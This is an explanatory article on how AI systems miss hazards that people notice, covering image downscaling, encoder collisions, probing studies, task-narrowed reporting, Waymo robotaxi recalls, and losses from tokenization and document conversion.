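# Hazards that people notice and AI systems miss: how to find perceptual blind spots before deployment

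## How a hazard that people notice can be missing for a machine

A perceptual blind spot in an AI system is a kind of feature that people reliably notice and that the system systematically fails to receive, keep or use. The failure recurs whenever that kind of feature appears, which distinguishes a blind spot from the occasional errors that all systems and people make. Blind spots occur in every medium from which AI systems take information. For example, document-conversion software drops the red that marked a sentence as a warning, a transcript records a caller's words but not that she whispered them, or a notice appears on a screen and disappears between two screenshots. Such gaps are hard to find in advance because the people who build and test a system tend to assume that it detects whatever is obvious to them, so they never test for it.

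An AI model receives information about the world through an input channel, which covers everything from the sensor to the software that resizes pictures, samples video, transcribes speech, converts documents or captures a screen. The model turns this input into a long list of numbers, called its representation, and all later steps work on those numbers. For images and sound, a part of the model called the encoder usually does this. *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (2025) describes most models that handle both pictures and text as having three parts: an image encoder, a small adapter that converts the encoder's output into a form a language model can accept, and the language model itself, which combines the picture with the user's words and writes the answer. Some recent models have no separate encoder; *What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?* (2026) lists Gemma 4 12B among them.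 These models still form a representation, but evaluators have no clear point at which to inspect it.

Machines can also read content that people cannot see, such as white text on a white page that instructs an AI agent. This reverse problem belongs to computer security because an attacker adds the hidden content, whereas the hazards discussed here are missing because information has been lost.

Suppose a technician photographs a machine and asks an AI assistant for its serial number. A small tag hangs on the switch with "do not start" handwritten on it. The assistant returns only the serial number, which is correct, and a scheduling program that was waiting for the number starts the machine. Anyone standing in front of the machine would have seen the tag and stopped. The tag could have been lost before the image reached the model, in the encoder, between the encoder and the answer, or in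 the choice of what to report. The reply is the same in all four cases, but a repair at the wrong stage won't help. For example, a sharper photograph makes no difference if the assistant found the tag and left it out of the reply. If the tag was only a grey smudge in the image the model received, a broader instruction won't recover the warning.

### Lost before the model

Vendors shrink pictures to save computation. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, scales down any image above a model's size limits and then divides it into blocks of 28 by 28 pixels. In an example from Anthropic's documentation, an A4 page scanned at 1,075 by 1,520 pixels has both sides under the 1,568-pixel limit, but it would fill 2,145 blocks, which is too many, so the software reduces it to 924 by 1,307. OpenAI gives developers a "detail" setting that controls similar preprocessing. On the low setting, the model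 receives a version of 512 by 512 pixels however large the original was, according to *Choosing the Optimal Image Input Detail Level in LLMs*, a test by OpenRouter, which sells access to many vendors' models.

Suppose the technician's photograph is 4,000 pixels wide and the letters on the tag are 40 pixels tall. If the software shrinks the photograph to 512 pixels wide, the letters will be about 5 pixels tall, with strokes thinner than a pixel. Under Anthropic's standard limits, the photograph would be about 1,270 pixels wide and the letters about 13 pixels tall, which most people could probably still read. A single software setting can therefore determine whether the model receives a legible warning.

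Average scores are a poor guide to this loss. OpenRouter ran five models on 1,730 exam questions in image form, and every one scored higher on the automatic setting than on the low one. gpt-5.5 rose from 65.2% to 79.0%, while gemini-3.5-flash rose only from 77.9% to 80.1%. A small picture may be enough for most exam questions, so a system could show a difference of only two points and still be unable to read any handwritten tags on the low setting.

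The check for this stage needs no access to the model. In the same-input human test, a person attempts the task from exactly the data the model receives, not from the original scene. Anthropic advises developers to resize images themselves before uploading, since the file they then hold is identical to the one the model gets, and *Using the Vision API*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, recommends doing so and looking whether the content is still legible. The tester should not have seen the original, because somebody who knows what the tag says will read it out of a smudge. If the tester cannot find the tag, a better model will not help; the channel has to change, with a closer photograph or a higher resolution. (Strictly, the pixels might still hold a faint statistical trace that software could pick up. Nobody should start a machine on the strength of that.)

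The data must also reach the tester in a form that people can perceive. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) illustrates this with a photograph of a lion printed next to the image file's raw code. The code contains more information than the printed picture, but nobody could read it fast enough to escape the lion.

### Lost in encoding

Suppose now that the tester reads the tag without trouble. The encoder may still turn the tagged and the untagged machine into nearly the same numbers. The name for this is a collision: two inputs that a person would treat differently and that the system represents as the same or nearly the same. Write x for the photograph with the tag, x′ for the photograph without it, and g for the whole computation from input to representation. In an exact collision

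g(x) = g(x′).

Any later step is a function h of the representation, so if g(x) = g(x′), then h(g(x)) = h(g(x′)) for every h. Using a larger language model, a better prompt or more reasoning time changes only h, so it cannot help the system tell the two photographs apart. If h involves chance, each answer has the same probability for both photographs. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) defines the failure this way for image classifiers, with the added condition that a human judge assigns x and x′ to different classes.

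Information theory has a more general version, which also covers partial loss. Let X be the fact of interest (tag or no tag), Y the representation, and Z an answer that the system computes from Y alone. The mutual information

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

measures how much knowing Y reduces uncertainty about X. H(X) is the uncertainty beforehand, one bit if half of all machines carry a tag, and H(X|Y) is the uncertainty that remains once Y is known. The data-processing inequality states that if X affects Z only through Y, written X → Y → Z, then

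I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y).

Processing can keep or lose information about the tag, but it cannot create any. Tulsiani (2025) gives a one-line proof in *Information and Coding Theory*. Since Z is computed from Y, adding Z to Y provides no new information, so H(X|Y) = H(X|Y,Z). Dropping Y can only leave uncertainty the same or raise it, so H(X|Y,Z) ≤ H(X|Z). The inequality holds for every link from the scene to the reply, including the resizing step. It stops applying only when information arrives by another route, such as a second photograph or the maintenance log.

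Researchers usually find near-collisions rather than exact collisions. A near-collision makes a distinction hard but not impossible. *Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024) looked for near-collisions in CLIP, an encoder trained to match pictures with captions and used in most open models of the time. It selected pairs of images that CLIP gave a similarity above 0.95, where 1 means that two representations point in the same direction, but that a second encoder, trained on images alone, gave less than 0.6. From these, the researchers built 150 pairs with plain questions, such as whether a dog faces left or right. People answered 95.7% of the questions correctly. Models got credit only for answering both questions of a pair correctly, and most scored below the 25% that guessing would give. The models date from 2023 and their scores are out of date, but the method of looking for collisions is still useful.

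Two photographs with nearly identical summary vectors can still be distinguishable to a system that receives a more detailed representation. *Exploring How Generative MLLMs Perceive More Than CLIP* (Li, Koh and Du, 2024) tested CLIP and LLaVA-1.5, a language model that receives images through the same CLIP encoder, with unchanged weights. Each item had two photographs, such as a mug to the left and to the right of a plate, and the model had to match both to their captions. CLIP got 1.9% of the left–right pairs right and LLaVA-1.5 got 93.2%. CLIP compares captions with a single vector that summarises the picture, whereas LLaVA-1.5 receives 576 vectors, one for each patch of the image, which hold the detail. A version of LLaVA-1.5 trained with only the summary vector got 8.7% of the pairs right, against 68.9% for a comparable version with the patch vectors. A near-collision in the summary vector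 is therefore weak evidence about a system that passes on more detail, and the representation to test is the one that the next step receives.

### Encoded but unused

A system can also keep the tag in its representation but produce an answer that does not depend on it. Evaluators usually check what a representation contains with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's internal numbers. An evaluator runs many photographs through the model, some with a tag and some without, and records the list of numbers h at a chosen layer (one of the successive steps of the computation). The evaluator then fits weights w and a constant b so that the score w·h + b is high for tagged machines and low for the others, and counts how often the score is right on photographs left out of the fitting. This does not change the model; Alain and Bengio compare probes to thermometers. If the probe is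 right far more often than chance, the representation contains the tag in a form that a weighted sum can pick out. A failed probe is weaker evidence, since the tag may be present in another form.

A successful probe also doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe reads. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that a representation can carry leftovers from earlier processing that no later computation uses. In neuroscience, Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2026) likewise distinguish a neural response that carries information about a feature from one that the brain uses, in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*. They hold that saying the brain uses a response is a causal claim, and that the best evidence for it comes from intervening on the response and observing what changes downstream.

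Zhang (2026), in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, blurred the part of an image that a question was about and compared the models' answers before and after. On 83 images where blurring had barely changed one model's output, linear probes on the encoders of six models distinguished blurred from clean images with 72–79% accuracy, while the models' top answer changed in only 2–11% of cases. This evidence is only suggestive, because guessing would give the probes 50% accuracy, the images were chosen because blurring them had little effect on one model's output, and a probe that detects blur may not detect what the blur hides.

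*Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (Zhou, Zhang and Wang, 2026) studies a case closer to that of the tag. It used 197 matched pairs of images, each pairing an ordinary animal with a copy that differed only in the feature under test, such as an ostrich with three legs. A small open model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, counted correctly on 138 of the ordinary images and 6 of the edited ones. In about half of the examples where it gave the familiar number, a probe could read the true count with high confidence at a middle layer. These probes were small neural networks, which are less trustworthy than linear probes because a complex probe may work out for itself something that the model never uses, as *Probing Classifiers* (2021) warns. But the researchers also copied internal states from the run on the edited image into the run on the ordinary one, and the answer shifted towards the edited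 count only when the states came from late layers. At the middle layers, the correct count was readable but had almost no effect on the output. The photographed machine fits this pattern if the model answers from what such machines usually look like, since they usually carry no tag.

### Noticed but not reported

Because the technician asked for a serial number, a system may leave out the tag even if it has registered it and would describe it when asked. Shin (2026), in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, measured this effect with 64 written radiology cases, each combining a lung nodule with an unrelated emergency such as a collapsed lung. When asked for all significant findings, GPT-4o reported the emergency almost every time. When asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule, it completed the work-up in 88% of cases but reported the emergency in only 8%. The result was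 similar with images: GPT-4o never mentioned a yellow star pasted onto a chest image when asked to count ribs, but nearly always mentioned it when told to describe everything.

Not all newer models improved. On a smaller set of cases, GPT-5 omitted the emergency in every valid answer and Gemini 2.5 Pro in nearly every one, while Claude Opus 4.8 reported it in 83–96% of cases even under the narrow instructions. Shin built the cases from templates and used language models to score the answers, so the percentages will not carry over to a hospital or a factory. The comparison within each case is more reliable because the same model, given the same input, reported the hazard under one instruction and omitted it under another.

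Sometimes a model's written reasoning includes a problem that its final answer leaves out. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2025) reports tests in which a picture did not fit the user's request. GPT-4o identified the problem in its reasoning in 40.9% of cases, but in its final answer in only 17.7%. The open models in the same tests showed little or no gap because their reasoning had mostly missed the problem too. An agent that writes "there is a tag on the switch" and then starts the machine has also failed at this stage.

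A model that doesn't mention a hazard may have failed to perceive it or just not reported it. *Beyond What They Say* (2026) notes that explanations omitting a visual cue don't show which happened unless a separate test checks whether the model can identify the cue. The easiest such test is to send the same photograph again with an open question, such as whether there is anything a person should know before switching the machine on. If the reply now mentions the tag, the model could perceive it but left it out the first time. The same question has to be asked about the photograph without the tag, because open questions can also lead models to invent things. GPT-4o claimed to find an artificial object 36% of the time in images to which Shin had added nothing.

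## What robotaxi recalls show about learning from incidents

Evaluators who cannot think of every blind spot in advance can try to learn from the failures of systems already in use. Self-driving taxis are a good test of how well this works, because US manufacturers must report safety defects to a public regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, filed the following five recalls in just under a year. Waymo owns all the cars, and in these recalls it either changes their software or restricts where and when they drive, rather than returning them to a factory.

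| Recall | Filed | Vehicles | What the cars did |
|---|---|---|---|
| School buses (25E084) | 10 December 2025 | 3,067 | Stopped or slowed for a school bus, then set off too early |
| Flooded roads (26E026) | 6 May 2026 | 3,791 | Slowed for floodwater but did not stop |
| Freeway construction zones (26E035) | 12 June 2026 | 3,871 | Entered construction zones and drove through at speed |
| Closed freeway lanes (26E086) | 19 November 2026 | 4,488 | Entered closed lanes and kept driving |
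| Manual traffic control | 19 November 2026 | 4,488 | Failed to stay stopped for police hand signals |

The first three counts come from Waymo's filings. The November count comes from *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) and appears to cover the whole fleet in both recalls. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* cites a press report that gave 3,871. That is the June figure, so the reporter probably carried it over.

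### What the cars had detected

US drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has swung out its stop arm, because children may be crossing. In August 2025 Waymo released software with a new method of predicting what other road users would do. Its cars already had a feature that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. Waymo explains in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that, with both in place, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the way and drove on before the bus had switched off its lights or pulled in its arm. These cars had detected the bus, since they stopped for it, but the rule about not blocking the bus then outweighed the rule about waiting for it.

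The flood case also began with a detection. On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), it detected "potentially untraversable flood water and proceeded at reduced speed". The word "potentially" makes it unclear what the software had worked out. It may have detected water without estimating the depth, or it may have lacked a sensible rule for acting when the depth is unknown. People often can't judge the depth of floodwater either, which is why a careful driver stops. An evaluator who checked only whether the car detects floodwater would have passed it.

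The construction-zone incidents are closer to simple perception failures. In April 2026, Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs and into planned roadworks six times. Waymo wrote in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) that the cars "did not recognize" the signs. That could mean that the lettering was too small in the camera image, that the software mistook the sign for another kind, or that it read the sign correctly but did not connect it with the ramp ahead.

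On 18 May seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones marking off a lane and into active roadworks. Waymo said in its filing that the software wrongly prioritised avoiding other dangers on the freeway "and/or" did not recognise the zone. These explanations place the failure at different stages, because only in the first did a car recognise the zone before driving into it to avoid another danger.

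The same uncertainty applies to the closed lanes in November. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes a description of cars "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes, which again combines a failure to recognise with a failure to act. Wilkins attributes the phrase to California's Department of Motor Vehicles, but his link leads to Waymo's filing.

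The recall over manual traffic control followed a collision. A Waymo was obeying an officer's directions at an intersection when something briefly blocked its view of the officer, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). When a passing truck blocks a human driver's view, the driver still knows that the officer is there and what the last signal was. The car probably did not keep this information, and a better camera in the same position would not have helped.

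Of these cases, only the Phoenix signs, and perhaps some of the other closed-lane entries, look much like a plain failure to see the hazard. In the rest, the software received information about all or part of the hazard but failed to keep it or use it properly.

### What the records leave out

NHTSA's recall form has a field headed "Description of the cause", which is blank in all three filings from December 2025 to July 2026. Readers have to infer the causes from the defect description and the chronology.

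The regulator's own summaries are even shorter. In its letter about the flood recall, NHTSA wrote that the software may let a car slow and then drive into standing water, but left out that the car had detected the water. NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026) also omits both causes that Waymo had joined with "and/or". Someone who read only these letters could easily conclude that the cars had failed to detect the water and the cones.

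Video can mislead in the same way. NHTSA opened its first school-bus investigation on 17 October 2025 after media reports, according to its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). In the incident that prompted it, the car came out of a side street on the right of the bus and passed in front, according to a letter from NHTSA. American school buses carry their stop arms on the left, so a viewer might well guess that the car could not see the arm. Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* dates this incident, in Atlanta, to 22 September 2025. Waymo's filing describes an event on the same date, apparently the same one, in which a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then went on. Waymo's engineers used the car's internal records, which no bystander has, to trace that event to the calculation about blocking the bus.

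Crash reports have the same weakness. In May 2026 a Waymo collided with another car at about 8 mph in Austin, Texas, at an intersection where police were directing traffic. The account of the approach in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* gives the car's movements: it stopped, waited for cross traffic to clear and drove into the intersection. It does not mention whether the software had detected the officers, or how it had interpreted their signals. (This may or may not be the collision behind the November recall.)

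Two incidents can also look identical from outside but have different causes. On 12 January 2026, two months after Waymo had finished its school-bus fix, one of its cars passed a bus in Austin while pupils were boarding. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reconstructs the event. It was published by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious transport accidents in the US. The car was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent a question to a remote worker in Michigan: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms.

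The software had registered that there might be a bus with active signals, and a person gave it the wrong answer. A list of violations would omit this and group the incident with those of the previous autumn, in which robotaxis also stopped for a bus and set off again. The NTSB's preliminary report does not cover what the worker could see. A same-input human test would help identify the cause. If other people given the same pictures also failed to find the lights and stop arms, the fault would lie in the video link, whereas if they found them easily, the worker made a mistake.

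Records also contain only the failures that somebody noticed and wrote down. Waymo counted 12 traffic citations in its filing. The Austin school district documented 19 violations and schools in Atlanta documented six more, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). NHTSA has its own total but treats it as confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). The bus in the January incident had cameras that photograph vehicles passing its stop arms. On a route without such cameras, the same behaviour might go unrecorded outside Waymo's own logs.

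A full investigation can reveal much more, as the NTSB's did after the first death of a pedestrian in a collision with a self-driving test car. On 18 March 2018, a car that Uber was testing struck Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The NTSB published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but recognised an emergency only 1.2 seconds before it, according to Smart Cities Dive. In between, the software classified her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, but never as a pedestrian, and failed to predict her path. The NTSB explained that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians" (quoted in Streetsblog USA, 2019). The safety driver was watching a video at the time. Uber's test cars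 had previously been in 37 other crashes and incidents, according to IEEE Spectrum, but most were minor rear-end collisions, which were unlikely to reveal this gap. Uber later told the NTSB that its revised software would have identified Herzberg and started braking more than four seconds before the impact, as Fortune (2019) reported. That is good evidence that the revised software would respond earlier in a repeat of the same crash, but weaker evidence that it would do so for other people in other unexpected places.

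### Why the same hazard came back

Waymo finished updating its cars with the school-bus fix on 17 November 2025. The update stopped the software from prioritizing getting out of another vehicle's way over staying stopped for a school bus. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 vehicles to assess whether the fix was adequate, having found that most of the incidents it knew of happened after the fix was complete. Opening a query does not mean NHTSA has found that the fix failed, and Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has had no citations since March. But a lack of citations doesn't rule out incidents, and schools are closed for part of that period.

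An early report of a repeat violation doesn't always mean that the fix failed. The Austin district complained that five of its 19 violations came after 5 November 2025, when Waymo had written to reassure it about software updates. Waymo didn't finish installing the update until 17 November, so some of the cars involved may have been running the old software. The January incident came after the rollout, but it doesn't show that the new ranking of rules failed, because the car stayed where it was until the remote worker gave the wrong answer. The fix may have worked as designed and still left another way for a car to pass a stopped school bus.

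On freeways, the pattern repeated through several fixes. After the Phoenix incidents in April 2026, Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' awareness of closures. It restricted freeway driving again after seven cars drove between the cones in May. On 16 June it began a software update meant to help the cars recognise construction zones better, give the zones more weight against other hazards, and slow down when they might be in one. Every driverless car had the update by 29 June. Between 1 October and 6 November, Waymo cars were in closed freeway lanes in eight more incidents. On 6 November, Wilkins reports, Waymo issued an update to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", and three days later three more cars entered lanes closed off with cones. California then barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety",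 and Waymo stopped freeway trips nationwide. It was still working on a remedy when it filed the November recall.

Part of the explanation may be that drivers recognize a closed lane whether it is marked by a sign on a ramp, a row of cones or a police car parked across the road, but these look very different to a camera. An incident supplies examples of only one or two of them, so software that engineers have improved to handle those examples may still miss the others. This explanation is plausible but unconfirmed, because Waymo has not published what each update changed. It does fit the order of events, since the software missed signs first and cones next.

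Another incident in November shows how varied these patterns are. California's highway police sometimes slow traffic with a rolling roadblock, in which a patrol car puts on its lights and weaves slowly across all the lanes so that nobody can pass. A Waymo tried to pass one and drove briefly onto the shoulder before police blocked its way. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With*, an article about the cars' trouble with human instructions from police and road workers, Hogan recalls that his own first rolling roadblock confused him. He still slowed down and stayed behind the police car, because he could guess that the officer did not want to be overtaken. Adding rolling roadblocks to the software's list of known situations would deal with this case but would not help the software handle other unfamiliar ones.

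Repeated incidents alone do not prove that a fix did nothing. If Waymo's cars drove many more freeway miles in October than in May, incidents could rise even though each mile had become safer. The public record doesn't include those mileage figures. The recall counts can't replace them because the June count covers only fifth-generation cars capable of driverless freeway driving, while the November count includes the sixth generation.

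A software change can also make a clean record out of date. Waymo's cars had the feature for keeping out of the way of buses before August 2025, and by Waymo's account it caused no trouble around stopped school buses until the company changed how the software predicted other road users' behaviour. The company did not intend to change how the cars treat school buses. Evidence from incidents, or from their absence, therefore applies to the version of the software that was running at the time.

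### Waymo's crash record

Waymo says its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, a figure that Rivers cites. Its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told The Robot Report that they have twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians. Such comparisons use the number of crashes per mile and an estimate of the same rate for human drivers in similar conditions. The results depend on which crashes count as serious and how closely the human drivers' roads match the robotaxis', and both figures come from Waymo itself. Still, a difference as large as 95% would leave a lot of room for error, so it deserves weight in judging whether robotaxis make roads safer overall.

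Waymo's overall crash rate doesn't measure blind spots. The company reported no collisions from the behaviour behind the school-bus recall and none from the closed-lane incidents in the autumn of 2026, so those incidents add nothing to the rate, however many there were. Even when a blind spot does cause crashes, an average can hide it. For example, if human drivers had 100 serious crashes over some distance, one of them in a closed lane, and robotaxis had five over the same distance, all in closed lanes, the robotaxis would have 95% fewer serious crashes overall but five times as many in closed lanes. These numbers are invented, but Waymo's published percentage doesn't rule out a pattern like this.

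People make bad mistakes around school buses too. In the January incident in Austin, five other vehicles passed the same bus, and Waymo's safety board looked at how often human drivers do this before deciding on the recall. But one driver's carelessness does not make the next one careless, whereas Waymo's cars share their software, so a gap in it can affect all of them at once. On 18 May, seven of them drove into roadworks in the same region. Road crews count on nearly every driver to respect their cones, so they have little protection if a whole fleet misreads them.

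A company with a good average safety record must therefore still decide what to do about a specific error it knows of. The Austin school district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while buses were picking up and dropping off children, and Waymo refused. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, the safety researcher Koopman asks what criteria a company should use to stop operating when there is documented proof that its software is breaking traffic law. He points out that Waymo could also have put safety drivers in the cars. Waymo did restrict or stop its driverless freeway trips three times in 2026.

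## Checking what is lost when text and documents are converted

Text is the easiest input to check, because an evaluator can print exactly what the model received and read it. A document usually goes through two conversions before it reaches a language model. Software extracts the text from the file, often a Word document or a PDF, and a tokenizer then splits the text into tokens, chunks that the model receives as numbers. Tokenization usually keeps every character but makes spelling hard for the model to use. Extraction often destroys information. For example, if a policy has one rule in red and the extracted text omits colour, later steps cannot reliably identify which rule was red.

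### What tokenization does to spelling

Most current language models use byte-pair encoding, according to Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) in *Broken Tokens?*. To build a vocabulary, the software splits a large body of text into bytes, which for English means single characters. It finds the most common pair of neighbours, merges it into a new token, and repeats this until the vocabulary is big enough. It never merges across a space. To encode new text, it splits the text into characters and applies the same merges in the order it learned them.

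Suppose a tokenizer trained on maintenance notes has learned the six merges below, and a new note says that a valve is "unlocked".

| Merge | Result |
|---|---|
| (start) | u · n · l · o · c · k · e · d |
| l + o | u · n · lo · c · k · e · d |
| c + k | u · n · lo · ck · e · d |
| lo + ck | u · n · lock · e · d |
| e + d | u · n · lock · ed |
| lock + ed | u · n · locked |
| u + n | un · locked |

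The tokenizer then replaces each token with its number in the vocabulary, say 318 for "un" and 2045 for "locked", and the model receives only those two numbers. A person can count the letters of the printed word one at a time. The number 2045 doesn't indicate that the token has six letters or that one of them is a "k", so the model must have learned this from other text during training.

A single wrong letter is also harder for a model to find. If a typist writes "unlooked" for "unlocked", seven of the eight letters on paper are still right, and a proofreader can point to the wrong one. The same six merges turn the misspelt word into un · lo · o · k · ed, five tokens instead of two, and only the first is unchanged. The model can easily detect that the input is different, but to identify the changed letter it must have learned how all the tokens are spelt.

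None of this is a collision. Write T(x) for the tokens of a string x. Software can turn the tokens back into the string, so

decode(T(x)) = x.

Two different strings normally have different tokens, because the same tokens can't decode to both strings. The exceptions are tokenizers that change the text first, for instance by lowercasing it or replacing unusual characters. An evaluator can detect these changes by decoding the tokens and comparing the result with the original string.

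### How well models recover the letters

*CUTE* (Edman, Schmid and Fraser, 2024) found that most models at the time seemed to know how their tokens were spelt but could not use this knowledge to edit text. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (Datta, Marreddy and colleagues, 2026) examined the internals of small open models of that generation. When asked whether a letter occurred one, two or three times in a word, the models did about as well as guessing. But their early and middle layers contained information about the letters, and a few components in the last layers lowered the probability of the correct answer. This is another case of information that a model encodes but does not use. The models had to answer without any written reasoning, which makes the task harder than it is in ordinary use.

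*Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) added the spelling of each token to the numbers that represent it, which improved letter counting by 14.8%. The model still could not reverse words, which requires manipulating the letters as well as knowing them.

Newer open models do much better on simple questions. *SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026) tested eight of them, with 2 to 32 billion parameters. When the prompt included four worked examples, most of the larger models scored above 90% on questions such as how long a word is or whether it contains a given letter. Without examples or written reasoning, accuracy on word length fell from 98% for single-token English words to 46% for words of six tokens or more. Gemma 4 31B received "undeclared" as the tokens unde · cl · ared and counted eleven letters instead of ten.

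Words with more tokens also tend to be longer, so that fall is weak evidence about tokenization. The same paper makes a better comparison, between English words and random strings of equal length. Tokenizers cut random strings into shorter pieces, about 1.9 characters per token against 3.2 for English. Of 197 comparisons, 25 showed a clear difference, and the random strings were easier in 23 of them. If unfamiliarity were the main difficulty, the English words should have been easier. *CharBench* (2025) likewise found that models had more trouble locating a character inside a longer token.

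In Larni and colleagues' test, the task closest to spotting a changed character was calculating edit distance, the fewest single-character changes needed to turn one string into another. The best model got 89% right, and no other got more than 43%. When the models had to copy out the text between two character positions in a document of 200 to 500 words, the best score was 6.75%. Larni and colleagues recommend ordinary software for both tasks. A model that can run code can compare two part numbers exactly with one line of code.

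They tested no frontier models, and recent evidence about those is thin. In April 2026 OpenAI announced that ChatGPT could count the r's in "strawberry", which chatbots had been getting wrong for years. TechRadar's *ChatGPT just announced it can finally pass the simple ‘how many “r”s* (2026) describes a test in which GPT-5.5 answered that question correctly but then said that "cranberry" has two r's, when it has three. This was one quick trial on a model that now has successors, so it does not show that today's best models fail at such questions.

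Models also make some counting errors that don't involve spelling. In *Counting as a Minimal Probe of Language Model Reliability*, Dai and Fan asked more than a hundred model variants to count long rows of one repeated symbol, a test designed to prevent tokenization from affecting the result. Every model lost count at some length, and many then answered with round numbers such as 500. So when a model miscounts letters in a long string, an evaluator can't assume that the tokenizer is the cause.

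For most hazards, whether a model understands a word matters more than whether it can spell it. Zheng and colleagues tested understanding by feeding models familiar text split in unusual ways, using valid tokens that the tokenizer would not have chosen. Averaged over 20 English benchmarks, Qwen-2.5-7B kept 93.4% of its normal performance with random splits and 90.8% when every character was its own token. OLMo-2-7B, the weakest of the three models tested, kept 73.1% and 62.0%. Splitting words into single letters even helped Llama-3.1-8B with counting, raising its score from 66.5% to 73.5%.

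Models apparently handle text split into single letters by putting the words back together. In *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) fed text to three models one letter at a time and could read many of the whole words from the models' internal activations. Removing those words from the early layers made the models' answers much worse, which is good evidence that the models rely on them.

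This ability is weaker outside English. Ghosh and Jyothi (2026), in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, repeated the test in 27 languages. Random splits lowered the average scores of three models by about 24%, 11% and 10%, and single-character splits lowered them by 41%, 16% and 21%. The losses were greater in languages whose words the tokenizer already breaks into many pieces. Ghosh and Jyothi left nine languages, including Bengali, Tamil and Telugu, out of their main comparison because one model's tokenizer already splits them almost into single characters. Byte-pair encoding merges frequent sequences, so rare words, specialist terms and languages with little training text get poor tokens, as Alqahtani, Nayeem and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Taking Tokenizers for Granted*.

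Deployed systems seldom receive such splits unless a developer changes the tokenizer after training, so these percentages do not measure everyday performance. They do mean that an evaluator should not rely on English results for a system that will read Tamil safety notices. In English, testing tokenization is worthwhile mainly where a single character matters, as in a dose, a part number or a drug name that resembles another. Most other losses in text happen earlier, when software converts the document.

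### Warnings that lose their colour

People who write workplace policies often colour or highlight the important rules. In *What the Author Wrote, What the Agent Reads*, Zhao, Pandey and Misra (2026) tested whether a language model can still find those rules after the document is converted. They work at Amazon and built one of the converters they tested.

The researchers started from 6,462 Word documents in a public collection of policies and procedures and selected 84 that had at least one marked requirement and at least three unmarked ones. A requirement counted as marked if the file's formatting data made it red or highlighted, so nobody had to judge what the document's author meant. They rejected documents in which only the marked sentences contained urgent words. The main experiment used the 76 documents for which every converter produced a text of manageable size. For each one, Claude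 Opus 4.6 had to list every requirement that the author had "singled out for special attention or elevated priority". A fixed word-matching rule, rather than another language model, scored the answers.

The main measure was F1, which combines two others. Precision P is the share of the listed requirements that really were marked, and recall R is the share of the marked requirements that the model listed. Then

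F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

For example, if a policy has ten marked requirements and the model lists eight requirements, of which six are marked, precision is 0.75, recall is 0.6 and F1 is about 0.67. F1 is low both for a model that lists everything, which has perfect recall but poor precision, and for one that lists a single safe choice, which has high precision but poor recall. The false-positive rate in the table is the share of unmarked requirements that the model wrongly listed. The recall figures are calculated from the published precision and F1.

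| Text the model received | Precision | Recall | F1 | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formatting kept, with labels such as "critical warning" | 0.82 | 0.59 | 0.690 | 1.1% |
| Same, without the labels | 0.81 | 0.48 | 0.605 | 1.0% |
| docx2python (keeps formatting) | 0.80 | 0.46 | 0.586 | 1.0% |
| Docling | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.150 | 4.3% |
| Plain text | 0.44 | 0.04 | 0.075 | 0.5% |

Docling is an open-source converter that prepares documents for language models. When given Docling's output, the model missed nearly nine in ten of the marked requirements, and four in five of the requirements it listed were ordinary ones. Its false-positive rate was about four times as high as when the formatting was kept. An agent working from such a list would treat the wrong rules as urgent, and nothing in the output would look incomplete.

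Zhao and colleagues attribute the false positives to guessing by a model that cannot see the marks. That fits the Docling results but not the plain-text results, where the model listed so little that its false-positive rate was lower than with full formatting. Docling keeps some formatting, and the model may have mistaken it for the author's marks. Either way, the missing colour led to false alarms with Docling and very few listed items with plain text, so an evaluator who looks only for false alarms could miss the loss.

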